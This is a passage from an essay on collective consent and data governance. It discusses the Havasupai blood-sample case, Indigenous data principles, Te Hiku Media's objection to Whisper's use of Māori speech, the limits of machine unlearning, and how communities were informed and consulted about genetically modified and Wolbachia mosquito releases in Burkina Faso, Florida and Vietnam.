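Data spreads when someone who already holds it finds another use for it. The best-known example involves the Havasupai, a tribe that lives at the bottom of the Grand Canyon in Arizona. More than half of the tribe's adults had type 2 diabetes.

In 1989 members of the tribe asked John Martin, an anthropologist at Arizona State University, why diabetes was increasing. He brought in Therese Markow, a geneticist, because diabetes had shown a genetic link in another tribe, according to *Developing Successful Collaborative Research Partnerships with AI/AN Communities*. The tribal council authorised a diabetes study in May 1990, and the researchers began drawing blood the next month.

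Accounts differ about what the donors agreed to. According to *Developing Successful Collaborative Research Partnerships*, about 400 people gave samples between 1990 and 1994, and all signed a form allowing researchers to "study the causes of behavioral/medical disorders". *Indigenous Peoples' human genomic sovereignty* reports about 100 donors in the first round and 130 later. It mentions the same form but says the researchers sought no written informed consent and spoke only of diabetes. *Designing Inclusive HPV Cancer Vaccines and Increasing Uptake among Native Americans* notes that the university's ethics committee had also approved work on schizophrenia, but donors said nobody had made this clear to them. They believed they were giving blood for diabetes research, and Stanford Law School's *The Havasupai Case and How to Make Consent Forms Better* reports that they thought they "might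 get a cure".

The team found no genetic link to diabetes and dropped that work in 1991 without telling the tribe. Researchers kept using the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the migration of the tribe's ancestors, and the university's team gave outside scientists access. About two dozen papers resulted. Mental illness carried a heavy stigma among the Havasupai, and a study of migration can contradict what a people believes about its origin. In their appeal brief, *Tilousi v. Arizona Board of Regents* (2008), donors said that the researchers had violated their "deeply held religious and spiritual beliefs".

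Carletta Tilousi, a member of the tribe, learned of the other studies in 2003 at the presentation of a doctoral dissertation. The tribe sued the following year. Stanford Medicine's *Genetic Research & Native Communities* lists the complaints: lack of informed consent, violation of civil rights, unapproved use of data and breach of medical confidentiality.

No court ever ruled on the merits of the Havasupai claims. A county court dismissed the suit, and in November 2008 the Arizona Court of Appeals revived it on a procedural point in *Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona Board of Regents* (2008). The court held that the plaintiffs' letter notifying the state of their claim did not have to include every fact they knew or name a separate sum for each defendant, as the AZAPP Blog's *Havasupai Tribe v. Ariz. Board of Regents* (2008) explains. In April 2010 the university's governing board settled, agreeing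 to pay $700,000 to 41 members, about $17,000 each if divided equally, and to work with the tribe on health, education and economic development, according to Bloomberg Law's *Settlement Agreement Ends 20-Year Case Over Disputed Use of Tribal Blood Samples* (2010). The university also had to return the samples and the study data, reports Phoenix New Times' *Havasupai Tribe Win Nice Settlement From ASU In Scandalous Blood-Sample Case*. The published papers remained in print.

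Markow denied any wrongdoing and said she had been doing good science. Her defence has some merit, since reusing samples spares people another blood draw and "behavioral/medical disorders" does cover schizophrenia. That wording matters a great deal if the case is only about individual consent. But the council had authorised a study of diabetes, and no form signed by individual members could widen the council's permission. The researchers also knew they could ask the council about a new study, because it had answered them before.

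Removing the donors' names would not have solved the problem. As *Secondary uses and the governance of de-identified data* described American rules, research on samples that nobody can link to a person falls outside the protections for human subjects. But a finding about inbreeding harms the tribe's members just as much if the samples are still labeled with the tribe's name.

### Review boards, OCAP and CARE

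Some tribes require researchers to get their approval. Since 1996, the Navajo Nation has had a research review board that approves studies before they begin and reviews manuscripts before publication. In 2002 the Nation also placed a moratorium on genetic research. A university committee mostly considers risks to individual participants, while a tribal board can consider how a study would affect the tribe. It can also require researchers to get permission again before reusing samples, a step missing in the Havasupai case. Since 2018, US federal regulations have explicitly recognised tribal laws that give research subjects additional protection, so a tribe can give its board's requirements legal force.

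First Nations in Canada went further in 1998 with four principles known as OCAP:

- *Ownership*: a community owns information about itself collectively, much as a person owns personal information.
- *Control*: it governs every stage of research, from the design to the use of results.
- *Access*: it can obtain its data wherever somebody else holds them.
- *Possession*: it, or a body it trusts, physically holds the data.

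Possession is the most practical of the four. Markow's team could reuse the Havasupai samples because the university had them in its freezers. If the tribe had kept the samples and lent them out for one study at a time, the researchers would have had to ask again for each new use.

The CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, are broader, covering collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. The Alliance wrote them in response to the FAIR principles of open science, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. CARE also addresses who benefits from reuse and who may forbid it. An archive can follow both sets of principles by listing a recording publicly while letting the community control access to it. But CARE is a set of aims, and an institution can endorse it without giving up control of any data.

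### Terms that travel with the data

Once a file is outside a community's control, the community's terms have to stay attached to it. Local Contexts, an organisation founded in 2010, provides labels that communities word themselves and attach to digital records. The Passamaquoddy people of Maine have added these labels to recordings of their songs that an anthropologist made on wax cylinders in 1890. The Library of Congress now holds the recordings, and one of the labels means "this is not sold". The standards body IEEE has developed a recommended practice for recording the provenance of Indigenous peoples' data, so that later users can find out where the data came from and under what conditions.

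A label only informs users, while a licence can also bind them, because it gives permission on stated conditions and a user who breaks those conditions may lose the permission. Labels and licences both depend on the next user reading them. Software that collects training data from millions of web pages may separate a sound file from the page that carried its terms, leaving the developer with the recording but not the conditions.

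### Te Hiku Media and Whisper

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, has tried to build AI on a community's own terms. It belongs to the region's *iwi* (tribes) and holds decades of recordings, many featuring elders who grew up speaking Māori. To transcribe the recordings, it needed a speech recognition system, which had to be trained on Māori speech matched with text.

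In 2018 the station invited Māori speakers to read phrases aloud through a website, in a competition between community groups. Karen Hao (2022), in *A new vision of artificial intelligence for the people*, reports that about 2,500 people made some 200,000 recordings in ten days, around 310 hours of speech. People knew who was asking for the recordings and why. Many already listened to the station, and a distant company would find it hard to earn the same trust.

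Te Hiku holds the recordings under a licence named after *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. It regards itself as their guardian rather than their owner, so it does not think they are its to sell. It grants access to organisations that respect Māori values, keep to the uses the speakers agreed to and pass the benefits back to Māori. When Lionbridge, an American company that gathers data for AI developers, offered to pay for Māori speech, Te Hiku refused. Its leaders recalled that schools had beaten children for speaking the language, and did not want foreign companies to sell it back to those children's descendants as a service.

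In September 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet. The accompanying paper, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022), lists 1,381 hours of Māori, more than four times what Te Hiku had collected in its campaign. The true amount may be lower, because Radford and colleagues found that most of their supposed Welsh translation data was English that their software had misidentified, and similar errors could affect other small languages.

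Te Hiku's staff objected in *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023). They asked where OpenAI had obtained the Māori recordings, and who had given it the right to build a model from them and give that model away. OpenAI had not named the recordings, so speakers could not find out whether their voices were among them. Te Hiku could not rely on the guardianship licence, because OpenAI had never asked for Te Hiku's collection or accepted the licence's terms.

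Whisper is free and Māori speakers can use it too, but Te Hiku objects to it partly because a poor model can fill the internet with incorrect Māori, and partly because of who will earn money from the language. The objection would apply even if the model were perfect, because people had spoken on the radio or in online videos to be heard, and a company used their speech to build a product without asking anyone responsible for the language.

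### What withdrawal can achieve after training

If OpenAI now agreed to honour a withdrawal, it could delete the recordings and leave them out of future models, and both steps would be worthwhile. Removing their effect from Whisper is much harder. During training, each example slightly adjusts a very large number of the model's parameters, and later examples adjust the same ones again, so no separate part of the model holds the Māori recordings.

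The sure way to remove withdrawn data from a large neural network is to retrain it without that data. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to reduce the computation this takes. The developer divides the data into parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. With twenty equal parts, removing one recording means retraining one model, or about 5% of the work. But if a people withdrew all its recordings and they had been distributed at random, they would probably be in all twenty parts, and the developer would have to retrain every model. If the developer had put them all in one part from the start, the retraining would still be about 5% of the work.

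The other approach, adjusting the finished model until it appears to have forgotten, is quick but unreliable. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested methods that try to preserve a language model's other abilities. The treated models still retained 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. When the researchers stored the parameters with less numerical precision, a routine way to save memory, the figure rose to 83%, so the knowledge had been hidden more than removed. These tests concerned particular texts, and a general ability to recognise a language is likely to be harder to isolate.

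A regulator can order a company to destroy a model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo storage firm, to delete the face recognition models it had built from users' pictures without proper consent. Such an order works if the company holds the only copies, but OpenAI released Whisper's weights publicly, so it could not delete every copy even if it were willing to.

A community therefore has most of its power before training begins, as a village does before the release of a self-sustaining gene drive. It can still negotiate in advance for a better way to withdraw its data later. FlexOlmo, a language model that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, lets each data holder train a separate module on its own machines and contribute only the module. The developer can later remove that module and keep the rest. An agreement could require this design, forbid open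 release of any model trained on the data, and set a date after which the developer must retrain without the data or ask for consent again. Removing the module would not affect copies that others had already made, so the ban on open release would matter as much as the design.

### Objections to collective control of data

It can be hard to establish who speaks for a people who live in many places. Te Hiku answers to the tribes of one region, but Māori live throughout New Zealand and in large numbers in Australia. The same problem arises in international forums. Andi Arimuya and colleagues note that Latin Americans make up a large part of the Indigenous delegation at the biodiversity talks, although many gene drive projects are meant for Africa. They made clear throughout their own dialogue that it did not seek anyone's consent, which was right because no affected people had chosen the group.

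This difficulty is greater for granting permission than for refusing it. Te Hiku can decline to hand over its own recordings without representing every Māori speaker. A developer that wanted approval to use the whole language would need a much wider mandate, perhaps from several tribal bodies or from a consent assembly of the kind Kyi and colleagues propose for training data. Without that mandate, the developer can still make agreements for particular collections.

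Community control could stop a member who wants to share her own data. A Havasupai woman whose brother had schizophrenia, for example, might have been glad for researchers to study her blood. A long moratorium on genetic research may also leave her people with medicine developed for others. That her DNA also describes her relatives is not enough reason to stop her, because this is true of everyone, and most people are still allowed to give blood for research.

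A better reply separates what she gives from what researchers do with the group's name. She could join a national study as an individual, while any study that samples, analyses or names the Havasupai as a people would need the council's agreement. Her choice could still affect the group, because a small population can be recognisable even when a study doesn't name it. A board can also make mistakes, so members need a way to appeal against its decisions and vote out the people who appointed it.

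Terms attached to data can be hard to enforce against outsiders. Copyright may protect a recording but not the language spoken in it. The Treaty of Waitangi, which Māori rely on in disputes with their government, binds the New Zealand Crown but not a company in California. A developer that ignores a label may never be caught, because it does not have to reveal what it trained on.

Terms are effective when the people bound by them will want something from the community again. A university that wants to keep working with a tribe has reason to follow its board's decisions, and archives, journals and funders can demand proof of permission before they release material, publish research or fund it. AI developers will also need new recordings, particularly of elders and of spoken dialects that barely appear online. A community that still holds such recordings can refuse to supply them, or attach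 conditions that a court will enforce as a contract. If recordings are already public, the community cannot object to uses it does not know about, so it would need a law requiring developers to disclose their training data.

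## Informing people and checking what they understood

The Havasupai donors had signed a form, but they believed they were giving blood for diabetes research. A whole village can misunderstand a mosquito project in the same way, even if the right people receive an accurate document and sign it. So a project has to explain its plans in words people use, and check what they have understood before it asks for a decision.

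### What people need to know

Guidelines on mosquito releases do not specify the minimum a community must know before it decides. For the release in Bana, Pare Toe and colleagues borrowed from the information sheets used in clinical trials. Their sheet covered the project's steps, the modified strain, the release and monitoring, the possible benefits and risks, and the freedom not to take part.

The project also listed what residents should understand: that the mosquitoes were genetically modified and the males sterile, how the team would release and recapture them, and that the release would not reduce malaria. The release was meant to measure how long the males survived and how far they travelled, using about 6,400 sterile males and 8,500 unmodified siblings. The point about malaria matters most, because villagers who expect protection are agreeing to something they will not get.

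Residents cared more about risks, benefits and practical arrangements than about how the genetic modification worked. That is reasonable, since people can decide whether to accept the insects without understanding how an enzyme works, but they do need to know what the project plans to do next. In March 2017, Scientific American's *A Revolutionary Genetic Experiment is Planned for a West African Village* reported from Bana that outreach staff had begun to talk about DNA but had not yet mentioned gene drives. Delphine Thizy, who directed the consortium's engagement work, said the team did not want people to expect a miracle soon, and that gene drives are hard to grasp anywhere.

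These reasons justify postponing a lesson on gene drives, but not leaving out the project's aim. The sterile males were preparation for gene drive mosquitoes, and a resident who objected to the later step might not have wanted to help with the first. Target Malaria's 2023 agreement model does commit the project to explaining its ultimate aims.

### Finding the words

The team's first Dioula phrase for the sterile males suggested castration. According to Chemonges Wanyama, Dicko and colleagues (2021), in *Co-developing a common glossary with stakeholders for engagement on new genetic approaches*, villagers knew castration from their livestock, so they imagined scientists physically castrating mosquitoes. They did not realise that the males would still mate. The project then developed a glossary in five steps:

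1. Staff listed the terms they needed, from "gene" and "swarm" to "consent".
2. They explained the science to linguists from a national research institute.
3. The linguists and researchers agreed on draft translations.
4. A small group of villagers explained what they took each phrase to mean and suggested better ones.
5. Staff compiled the glossary and trained their colleagues to use the same words.

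The new phrase for the sterile males is a full sentence describing modified males whose mates lay eggs that are not viable. The team explained inheritance using the example of albinism, which people in the area already knew ran in families. In Uganda, villagers preferred a familiar word for sterility to the linguists' more accurate one, even though the familiar word literally means a woman who cannot bear children.

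The work cost about $2,000 in each West African country, apart from staff time, and took around two months of effort spread over five to seven months. This is cheap for a project that lasts years, but in Bana it came after the castration phrase was already in circulation, and staff had to keep correcting it. Village leaders had chosen the people who tested the words, partly for their eloquence, so the group could have missed phrases that confused others. Chemonges Wanyama and colleagues did check the new terms with residents who had other native languages, and found that these residents understood the terms too.

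Even people who speak the same language as the researchers may not know their vocabulary. In Britain, the groups who helped write trial leaflets for *Co-design of resources to support researchers* removed the term "ethics committee" because many readers might not recognise it. They also added contact details for an independent organisation that takes complaints.

Many people in Bana could not have used a leaflet, so the team explained the project with 22 picture panels on poster-sized sheets, which staff discussed with individuals and groups. When residents asked for more variety, the team added a play about the release. At critical times, meetings took place as often as every week. *Safety, reactogenicity, and immunogenicity of a 2-dose Ebola vaccine regimen* describes the plan for a vaccine trial for pregnant women, which included a video in Kinyarwanda with pauses for questions and a compulsory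 test afterwards. Pictures, plays and videos help only if people can interrupt with questions, because the team learns from those questions what it has failed to explain.

### The household surveys in Bana

The institute that runs the project in Burkina Faso surveyed Bana in 2014, when engagement began, and again in 2019, four months before the release. Both times, interviewers asked the same 77 questions in Dioula, and people answered in their own words.

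| Belief or knowledge | 2014 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Male mosquitoes transmit malaria (false) | 78% | 10% |
| All mosquitoes transmit malaria (false) | 76% | 16% |
| Fatty foods transmit malaria (false) | 35% | 1% |
| Female mosquitoes transmit malaria (true) | 94% | 97% |
| Knows about mosquito swarms | 4% | 53% |
| Knows the role of swarms in mating | 3% | 30% |

The change in the first row matters most for the decision. The project was about to release males, and in 2014 most residents would have thought that those males could give them malaria, but by 2019 few did. Most people still did not know what swarms have to do with mating, but they could make a sound decision without knowing this.

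People understood the release itself less well. Only 76 of 126 could describe the plan to release male mosquitoes whose matings would produce no offspring. Pare Toe and colleagues report this as 56%, but 76 of 126 is 60%. The other 50 knew only that the mosquitoes were genetically modified. In all, 138 of 148 people said the mosquitoes were not dangerous, and 143 of 148 agreed to the research. So at least 44 people must have agreed to a release they could not describe.

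The published results also leave out two of the most important questions: how many residents knew that the release would not reduce malaria, and how many knew that the village could refuse it. A resident who says the mosquitoes are "not dangerous" is expressing confidence in the project, but may be unable to name a single risk.

The survey has other weaknesses. The stated method was to interview one person, usually the head, in each of Bana's 130 households, but the table covers 179 people in 2014 and 149 in 2019. Pare Toe and colleagues do not explain the difference. If some households supplied several people, those households count for more, and their members may have learned from one another. There was also no comparison village, so other malaria campaigns may account for part of the improvement. The interviewers worked for the institute that wanted to carry out the release, which gave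 residents a reason to be polite. The 2019 survey came too late to inform the representatives' original decision, although the team used it before asking them to confirm their approval.

### The project's audit of itself

An earlier check took place in September 2017, before the signatures. Three auditors assessed the engagement work against 49 criteria under eight themes, including information, consultation and complaints. One was Target Malaria's global engagement manager, one worked for its team in Mali, and the third was an outside specialist. They read records, watched meetings and interviewed staff and residents. The criterion on information required people in Bana to explain in their own words what the release would involve and what the project would expect of them.

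The auditors found good understanding among men, women, leaders and young people in Bana, but less in Souroukoudingan, the project's second field site, and among regional and national groups. The audit had practical consequences, which is a point in its favour. The project increased its work where understanding was weaker and checked again before it asked Bana's representatives for a formal decision.

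But the project was testing its own work. One auditor managed engagement for the whole consortium, and the local engagement team introduced the auditors to the people they interviewed. Pare Toe and colleagues acknowledge that the audit was an internal tool and did not guarantee that the village's decision met ethical standards. Inf'OGM, a French organisation that monitors genetically modified organisms, reports in *Burkina Faso : des lâchers en vue du forçage génétique* (2020) that it asked for the signed consent form but could not get it. The project told Inf'OGM that the audit was an internal document and not public. Pare Toe and colleagues later published a summary and a sample of the criteria, but outsiders would need the full results to judge whether the auditors had been strict.

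### What visitors heard in the villages

Zahra Moloo, the journalist who thought Target Malaria should seek everyone's consent, visited Bana in October 2018, a year after the audit and after the representatives had signed. Moloo (2018) reports in *Burkina Faso's Mosquito Controversy* that both the village chief and the customary chief believed releasing the sterile males would reduce malaria. This was the misunderstanding the project had most needed to prevent, and a chief was among those who signed for the village. The interviews were tense, and the chiefs may have meant that the research would help eventually, but an independent tester would have had good reason to ask them again.

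A farmer away from the village centre thought that the sterile males would bite other mosquitoes and make them sterile too, so that people bitten afterwards would not get malaria. Another said nobody from the project had explained it to her. None of the residents Moloo interviewed knew of any risks, or knew that the project ultimately aimed to eliminate the malaria-carrying mosquitoes. The project's scientists say they want to reduce one species enough to stop transmission, not make it extinct. A local official told Moloo he had advised Target Malaria to send small teams around the whole village, but he thought it had not done so.

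Moloo was not neutral either. Inter Pares' *Genetically modified mosquitoes in Burkina Faso* (2018) says that the Canadian organisation, which calls gene drive mosquitoes "a false solution", helped pay for her trip. ETC Group, another opponent, co-produced the resulting film, according to Warscapes' *Releasing gene drive mosquitos in Burkina Faso requires local consent*. But what she heard is consistent with the project's own survey, in which four in ten people could not describe the release a few months later.

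The residents had also heard mostly from one side. Thizy told Inf'OGM that local discussions were open to everyone but that the project did not specifically invite critics. Before a village decides, it should hear from someone who thinks it should refuse, though not every meeting needs a debate.

### Understanding in clinics and on websites

Bana's results look less unusual beside those from clinical trials. Tam, Huy and colleagues (2015), in *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades*, combined the results of 103 studies and found that understanding had not improved in thirty years. About 76% of participants understood that they could withdraw at any time and 70% understood the study's purpose, but only 52% understood that chance would decide which treatment they received, and only 55% could name at least one risk.

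Other studies have also found poor understanding. *The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021) concluded that only a small minority of patients clearly understood every part of what they had agreed to. *Compliance with research ethics in epidemiological studies targeted to conflict-affected areas* reports that 26% of people in a malnutrition survey in a conflict-affected part of Ethiopia knew it was research, and 27% knew they could withdraw.

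So Target Malaria probably informed Bana about as well as many doctors inform their patients. That is only a partial defence, because villagers cannot leave a release if they learn something alarming halfway through, as patients usually can in a trial. Villagers therefore need to understand a release better beforehand than clinics often require of patients.

People's approval of a technology does not show that they understand it. Diarra, Sogodogo and colleagues (2026), in *Awareness, Risk Perceptions and Acceptability of Genetically Modified Mosquitoes for Malaria Control*, surveyed 874 heads of household in Mali in 2025. Only 18% had heard of modified mosquitoes before the survey. After a short explanation that did not distinguish sterile males from gene drives, 88% felt positive about introducing the mosquitoes and 77% of those who answered would accept them, mostly on condition that tests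 first showed no harm. Only 36% believed the mosquitoes were fully safe. A project that counted only supporters could report overwhelming agreement from people who had mostly learned of the technology minutes earlier.

Online consent usually lacks even the conversation that a clinic or a village meeting provides. Very few people give close attention to consent notices, according to the research that Kyi and colleagues review. The notices are long and full of legal terms, and they appear so often that people stop thinking about them. Some have designs that steer people towards accepting. Some readers are children or do not know the notice's language. When someone clicks "accept", the company gets a record of consent but does not learn what the person understood.

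Shorter notices would help only partly. Global Privacy Control, a browser setting, spares people repeated requests by letting them state a preference once for many websites. But people still have to understand the choice, and they cannot easily allow one use of their data while refusing another.

### How to design a test of understanding

A test should concentrate on what could change a person's decision. For a mosquito release, the tester could ask residents:

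- What could go wrong?
- What do the researchers not know yet?
- Will this release reduce malaria here?
- What happens if the village says no, and can it change its mind later?
- What does the project want to do afterwards?

Residents should answer in their own words, because they can guess the answers to true-or-false questions. Chaisson, Kass and colleagues (2011), in *Repeated Assessments of Informed Consent Comprehension among HIV-Infected Participants*, used a quiz of 20 true-or-false questions in Botswana, and somebody who guessed every answer would get ten right on average. But they repeated the quiz every six months, which would also suit a long mosquito project, because people forget and new adults join the village.

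The project should set the pass mark before anyone takes the test. A Kenyan HIV study, *Reported willingness to participate in a hypothetical HIV vaccine trial*, required eight correct answers out of ten and allowed two attempts. An Indian study, *Optimizing the HIV/AIDS informed consent process in India*, required six out of eight. One of its questions was whether a woman could refuse the HIV test, and she could get it wrong and still pass. The questions on risk and refusal should therefore each have their own pass mark.

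A village also needs a different kind of pass mark, based on how many residents understand. Target Malaria's published targets for Bana list what people should know but not what share of them should know it, so nobody can say whether 60% was a pass. A rule could require, for example, that 80% of adults answer each essential question correctly. If fewer do, the team should explain the project again and postpone the decision. Residents who gave wrong answers must keep their say, because the team is responsible for explaining the project well enough.

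Requiring everyone to pass a comprehension test would be unrealistic. *Lessons learnt from the first controlled human malaria infection study* (Hodgson, Juma and colleagues, 2015) describes a trial in Nairobi that deliberately infected healthy adults with malaria. Volunteers had to answer every question correctly within three attempts. All 146 people screened had finished secondary school, yet none passed the first time and 55% needed all three attempts. Staff explained the difficult points between attempts, which is useful teaching, but some volunteers may have just memorized the answers. Using new questions for each attempt would make this less likely.

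The tester should break down the results by sex, age, ethnic group and part of the village. Otherwise, a village where 85% of adults understood the plan would pass an 80% mark even if the other 15% were everyone on the outskirts. If the tester randomly samples only 20 people from a group, a result of 80% has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way. In a village of a thousand, the tester can avoid this sampling error by interviewing every adult in a small group.

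An independent tester has less reason to be lenient, but can also frighten people. In coastal Kenya, a separate team from the same research programme questioned 189 parents and other carers who had agreed to enrol children in a malaria vaccine trial. Only 29% correctly answered whether a vaccinated child could still get malaria (Molyneux, Gikonyo and colleagues, 2007, *Incorporating a quiz into informed consent processes*). During the quiz, one mother withdrew and demanded that the team destroy her child's blood sample so that it could not be used for devil worship. Her protest revealed widespread rumours about blood, and the researchers held public meetings to show how the laboratory used it. But many parents disliked being taken aside and questioned unexpectedly.

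The scores were misleading too. Only 35% gave a correct answer about the purpose of the research, but later discussions suggested that many more had understood it and that the question was badly worded. Molyneux and colleagues think interviewers from the trial team, or a less formal group discussion, might have worked better. That is good advice for teaching, but a group discussion can hide individual confusion, and a project should not judge how well it has informed people. As a reasonable compromise, project staff whom people already know could announce the test and explain its purpose. Local interviewers not employed by the project could then try out the questions, ask them in private and publish the results.

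### When nobody can list the effects

Some questions can't be answered before a release. Moloo recounts that when the president of Nasso, the village next to Bana, asked what the experiment would lead to, Target Malaria's staff replied that they would know more once they had the results. The answer was honest but not very useful. The staff could also have told him which harms they had looked for, which they could not rule out, and who would tell Nasso if something went wrong.

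The developer of a general-purpose AI system has the same difficulty on a larger scale. Neither the developer nor an organisation that adopts the system can give people a complete list of effects. They can tell people only its scope, its known harms, what remains unknown and who will watch. A hospital that wanted to replace its interpreters with AI could explain:

- *Scope*: which languages and appointments the system will cover, for how long, and what the hospital will not use it for.
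- *Known harms*: how often it made serious errors in tests on similar conversations, and how much work the interpreters will lose.
- *What is unknown*: for example, how well it handles a dialect that nobody has tested, or whether doctors will stop noticing its mistakes.
- *Who will watch*: who records errors, where patients can complain, and what results would make the hospital switch it off.

Patients can make an informed decision about a trial on these terms, much as people join drug trials without knowing every side effect. Their agreement would cover only the system and uses the hospital had described. If the supplier replaced the model, or the hospital wanted to use it in emergencies, the hospital would have to explain the change and ask again. The developer of an open-weight model can warn people about known harms and admit what it does not know, but it cannot tell them the scope of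 its use or who will monitor it, so their agreement to the release would not be informed.

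## Reaching a decision and counting dissent

People who understand a proposal equally well can still disagree about it, so a community needs a way to reach a single decision. The choice of method can determine the outcome, especially when a few people object strongly to something most of their neighbours want. Communities facing mosquito releases have voted in referendums, signed household consent forms and answered surveys. Nobody has yet tried a consent assembly, a randomly selected group that would decide on everyone's behalf.

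### Two votes in the Florida Keys

The dispute in Key Haven, where residents put up the "No Consent" signs, led to a public vote. Oxitec, a British company, wanted to release three million male *Aedes aegypti* there, modified so that most of their offspring would die. Opposition had begun years earlier, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists recalls that the Key West City Commission objected to Oxitec's plans in 2012. In November 2016 the elected board of the Florida Keys Mosquito Control District put two non-binding questions on the ballot, one for Key Haven and one for the rest of Monroe County, which includes the Keys. Roen, in *Key Haven residents vote against mosquito test*, gives the results:

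| Voters | For the trial | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Key Haven | 224 (35%) | 419 (65%) |
| Monroe County | 23,218 (58%) | 16,912 (42%) |

Most board members had said they would follow the public vote, according to Scientific American, but the county had voted for the trial and Key Haven against it. Voters across the county would benefit if the method worked, while Key Haven's residents would be the first to live among the insects. Eleven days after the vote, the board dropped Key Haven and approved a trial elsewhere in the Keys, at a site it had yet to choose, according to KUNC's *Florida Keys Approves Trial Of Genetically Modified Mosquitoes To Fight Zika*. The board's vote was three to two, according to Gov1's *Florida Voters Move GMO Mosquitoes Trial, Zika Solve Forward*.

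The board deserves credit for respecting a refusal that did not bind it. But its solution was flawed because nobody had asked the next neighbourhood about holding a trial there. The board's chairman pointed out that only two precincts in the county had voted against the mosquitoes. People in the other precincts, however, had voted when the proposed site was Key Haven, and some may have been approving a trial on an island other than their own.

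The wording may also have helped the supporters. The Key Haven question, which Contagion Live's *Election Results Show Split on Using GMO-mosquitoes in Florida* quotes, gave the trial's purpose as suppressing "an invasive mosquito that carries mosquito-borne diseases" but mentioned no risks. WLRN (2016) reported that a campaign for the trial also put up signs and sent mailers around the Keys.

The approved trial never took place. Oxitec withdrew its federal application in 2018 to apply again with a new strain (WGCU News' *GMO Mosquito Application Withdrawn* (2018)). The new strain kills only daughters, so sons survive and pass on the trait for a few generations. Federal and state agencies approved a trial of it in 2020. Monroe County had recorded 47 dengue cases that year, its first surge in almost a decade, according to Science News' *Genetically modified mosquitoes have been OK'd for a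 first U.S. test flight* (2020). That August, after two hours of contentious testimony, the district's board approved the trial by four votes to one.

This time the residents had no vote. The board rejected a proposal for another referendum that November and received more than 2,000 comments from Floridians opposing the release, according to *GMO mosquitoes approved for release in Florida Keys* by Friends of the Earth, which campaigned against the trial. The comments came only from people who chose to write, so they cannot show how many residents opposed the release, as a second referendum could have. The 2016 result was a poor substitute, since it concerned a different mosquito and the county had less dengue at the time.

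Three seasons of releases followed. The mosquitoes emerged from boxes placed on private land with the owners' permission, according to the Keys Mosquito Project's *Fact Sheet*. The releases ended in 2024. The next step, according to the Florida Keys Mosquito Control District's *Oxitec Mosquito Trial*, is for the US Environmental Protection Agency to decide whether to register the product for general use.

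### Household consent and surveys for Wolbachia releases

The World Mosquito Program, formerly called Eliminate Dengue, has much more experience asking communities. It releases *Aedes aegypti* carrying *Wolbachia*, a bacterium that hinders dengue. Unlike Oxitec, which releases only males, the program also releases females, which bite, and the bacterium can persist in the wild population after releases stop.

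The programme began at its second potential site, Tri Nguyen, by asking residents how they wanted to decide. Tri Nguyen is a fishing village on a small island off Nha Trang in Vietnam. *Designing a Community Engagement Framework for a New Dengue Control Method* (McNaughton and Duong, 2014) describes 46 meetings there in 2010, attended by 661 residents. Residents wanted the government's approval and the agreement of at least one member of every household. One resident said it would be "perfect if 100% of people agree". In a 2009 survey of 100 households, 86 had found the Wolbachia method acceptable, one had found it unacceptable and 13 were undecided.

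Staff followed this advice before a release in 2014 and asked each household for written consent. Hien, Anh and colleagues (2022) report in *Environmental factors influence the local establishment of Wolbachia in Aedes aegypti mosquitoes* that 695 of 715 registered households (97.2%) agreed, four refused and 16 did not complete the form. But Hien and colleagues also put the total number of households at 821, so about a hundred may have been missing from the register and never received a form.

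The team released mosquitoes only outside houses whose residents had agreed. This probably made little difference to the four households that refused, because most of the village is packed into 22 hectares and mosquitoes fly between houses. After 27 weeks of releases, at least 77% of the *Aedes aegypti* caught in each part of the village carried Wolbachia.

In Cairns, Australia, where 97% of residents in the release areas consented, a refusal had more effect. Staff also left out the properties next door to anyone who refused, and offered them traps. Singh reports that tensions still arose between the team's promise not to force the technology on anyone and the wishes of those who refused. A buffer of this kind also disadvantages neighbours who said yes, because they get no release on their own land.

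As the programme moved to larger places, it relied more on surveys. Vinh Luong, a district of Nha Trang with 2,846 households in the release area, received mosquitoes in 2018. Staff released them by the roadside, one cup in each 50-metre square, so no household's answer affected where they went. Hien and colleagues describe three surveys of 370 people each:

| Answer | Before engagement | After engagement | Three months into the releases |
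|---|---|---|---|
| Supports releases and would take part | 66.2% | 83.8% | 88.1% |
| Supports releases but would not take part | 25.1% | 13.2% | 7.0% |
| Undecided | 6.5% | 2.4% | 4.1% |
| Does not support releases | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

The ethics committee also required signed consent from a sample of households, which in effect waived it for the other 87%. The sample was the same 370 households that had answered the second survey, in which two had opposed the releases and about nine were undecided, yet all 370 signed. They may have changed their minds, a different member of the family may have answered, or people may find it harder to refuse a form than to express doubt in a survey. Representatives of 828 households then approved the releases aloud at public meetings, again with no objections. Signatures and spoken approvals alone would have shown no dissent in Vinh Luong.

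A reference group reviewed whether the engagement had followed the programme's principles, and the local authority gave the final approval. The group's members came from government organisations and official community unions, so opponents had no obvious representative among them. In Fiji, Kiribati and Vanuatu such groups had more power, because releases could not start without their endorsement.

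*Successful introgression of wMel Wolbachia into Aedes aegypti populations* reports acceptance of 93 to 98% in those three countries. Interviewers explained the method and asked whether people approved of releasing mosquitoes "with good bacteria to reduce dengue", a description few people would object to. In Suva, the capital of Fiji, 98% approved just before the release, although only 42% had heard of the programme. The campaigns made more people aware of it but did not raise acceptance, which was already above 90%. Like the survey in Mali, these surveys are better evidence of little organised hostility than of considered agreement.

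Singapore, which releases only male mosquitoes carrying Wolbachia, told residents that it could not exempt individuals. *A Household-Based Survey to Understand Factors Influencing Awareness, Attitudes and Knowledge* explains that the scale of the releases and the insects' behaviour made exemptions unfeasible. Telling residents this was at least more candid than giving them a consent form that suggests a household can keep the mosquitoes away. In a 2016 survey, more than 90% of households had no concerns.

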